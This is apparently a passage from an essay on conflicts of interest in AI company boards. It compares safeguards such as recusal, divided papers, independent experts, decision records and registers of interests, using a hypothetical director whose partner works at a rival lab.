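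The effect is small, about 1.5% of the average rate on these loans. Italy may also have been unusual. *The Curious Case of Italian Interlocking Directorates*, by Ghezzi and Picciau, cites studies that found more links among financial companies there than in other EU countries. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Italian interlocking ban* (2022) notes that evidence on the ban's effectiveness conflicts, and that some studies found the links declined but did not disappear completely.

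Barone and colleagues also cite a study of the same ban in which listed companies that became less central in Italy's network of directors had lower stock returns. That study included companies outside finance, where shared directors may pass on useful knowledge without helping a competitor. Lower returns for a bank's shareholders could also reflect cheaper loans for its customers.

The Italian study is good evidence that shared directors can weaken competition and that a ban can partly reverse this. But it measured prices, so it doesn't show whether a ban would stop AI companies from learning each other's research plans. The Italian ban, like Section 8 in the United States, also did not cover a director's spouse.

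### The director of Lab A

A ban on interlocks would not affect the Lab A director whose partner is an executive at Lab B, because she sits on only one board. The table shows what other safeguards would do when the paper about the failed safeguard arrives.

| Safeguard | Her bias | A leak to Lab B | The board missing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the relationship | Colleagues can allow for it, though perhaps not enough | No direct effect | No effect |
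| Recusal from the vote | She can still persuade others | No effect if she has read the paper | No effect |
| Recusal from papers, discussion and vote | Mostly removed | Mostly prevented | More likely, because she is the only expert |
| Withholding the training details | No effect | Protects the method but not the launch date | Slightly more likely |
| Selling her shares in Lab B | Her partner's job and shares still matter | No effect | No effect |
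| A waiting period before she joins Lab B | Reduces the pull of a future job | Does not cover conversations at home | No effect |
| A fixed term | Ends when she leaves | Stops her learning new secrets after she leaves | More likely while her successor learns |
| A ban on partners of rivals' executives | Removed | Removed | More likely unless Lab A finds another expert |

Lab A could combine several of these safeguards. The board's lawyer, who knows about the director's partner, would check the paper before anyone sent it to her. Engineers would split it into two parts, one describing the failure and the other describing the training method. She would read only the first part, explain to the other directors how serious the failure was, and leave before they discussed the launch. An outside expert with no tie to Lab B would read the second part and advise the board on whether the engineers'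 explanation was right.

This would protect the training method and let the board use some of her expertise. She would still know that the safeguard had failed, and could guess that the launch might be late. Her explanation could also be biased, so the outside expert should comment on the failure too. Dividing the paper might take a day or two, and Lab A would have to do the same for almost every important safety decision. Appointing another director who understood the subject would be simpler, if Lab A could find one.

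None of these safeguards helps if the engineers mistake the failure for a glitch and never write the paper. To catch that mistake, Lab A would need an internal auditor, an outside tester or a channel for employees to report concerns.

### Proposals for AI companies

Fan and Nguyen want to change corporate law so that AI startups must have a safety committee on their boards. The committee would be clearly responsible for asking about safety, and managers would know where to send bad news. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees, and Anthropic's consisted of a drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief. The law could require at least one member with technical expertise, although startups would then compete with the largest labs for the same few experts. If the committee had to approve each release, it could delay some, so members would need to be available at short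 notice.

Overseers could instead hire their own experts. Critics of Anthropic's trust have suggested that it employ a safety researcher who would own no Anthropic shares and whom the company could not fire. This person could talk to engineers, read test results and tell the trustees what to ask. That seems more useful than expecting a former central banker to learn how to evaluate a model, and it would not have to delay a release. The main drawbacks are the salary, one more person who knows the company's secrets, and one fewer expert for the labs or outside evaluators. The researcher would also probably have worked at a lab and might still have friends there.

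Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies complete a written record of every important decision before acting on it. The record would name who made the decision and show what happened to any objection. Objectors' pay and promotion should not depend on the decision. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary that did not identify the objectors. The proposal starts with publication, which a company can do alone, and would eventually give the supervisor the power to stop a system.

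Such a record could also show which directors had recused themselves and whether they had already seen the papers. Keeping it would take time, since the proposal covers many choices made long before a release, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. If the rules applied to too many decisions, staff might fill in the forms without thinking.

A public register of interests would list overseers' shareholdings, outside jobs and sources of research funding. It would barely slow a company down, and people outside the boardroom could use it to discount an overseer's opinion without worrying about offending a colleague. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that some candidates would give up a conflicting interest rather than disclose it. Other experts might refuse to serve to protect their privacy.

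Family ties are harder to publish because publication exposes people who never took on an oversight role. Shivon Zilis said that publicity about her relationship with Elon Musk would put her children at risk. A company could record such ties in a confidential part of the register, and a lawyer who does not report to its managers could decide which papers each director may see.
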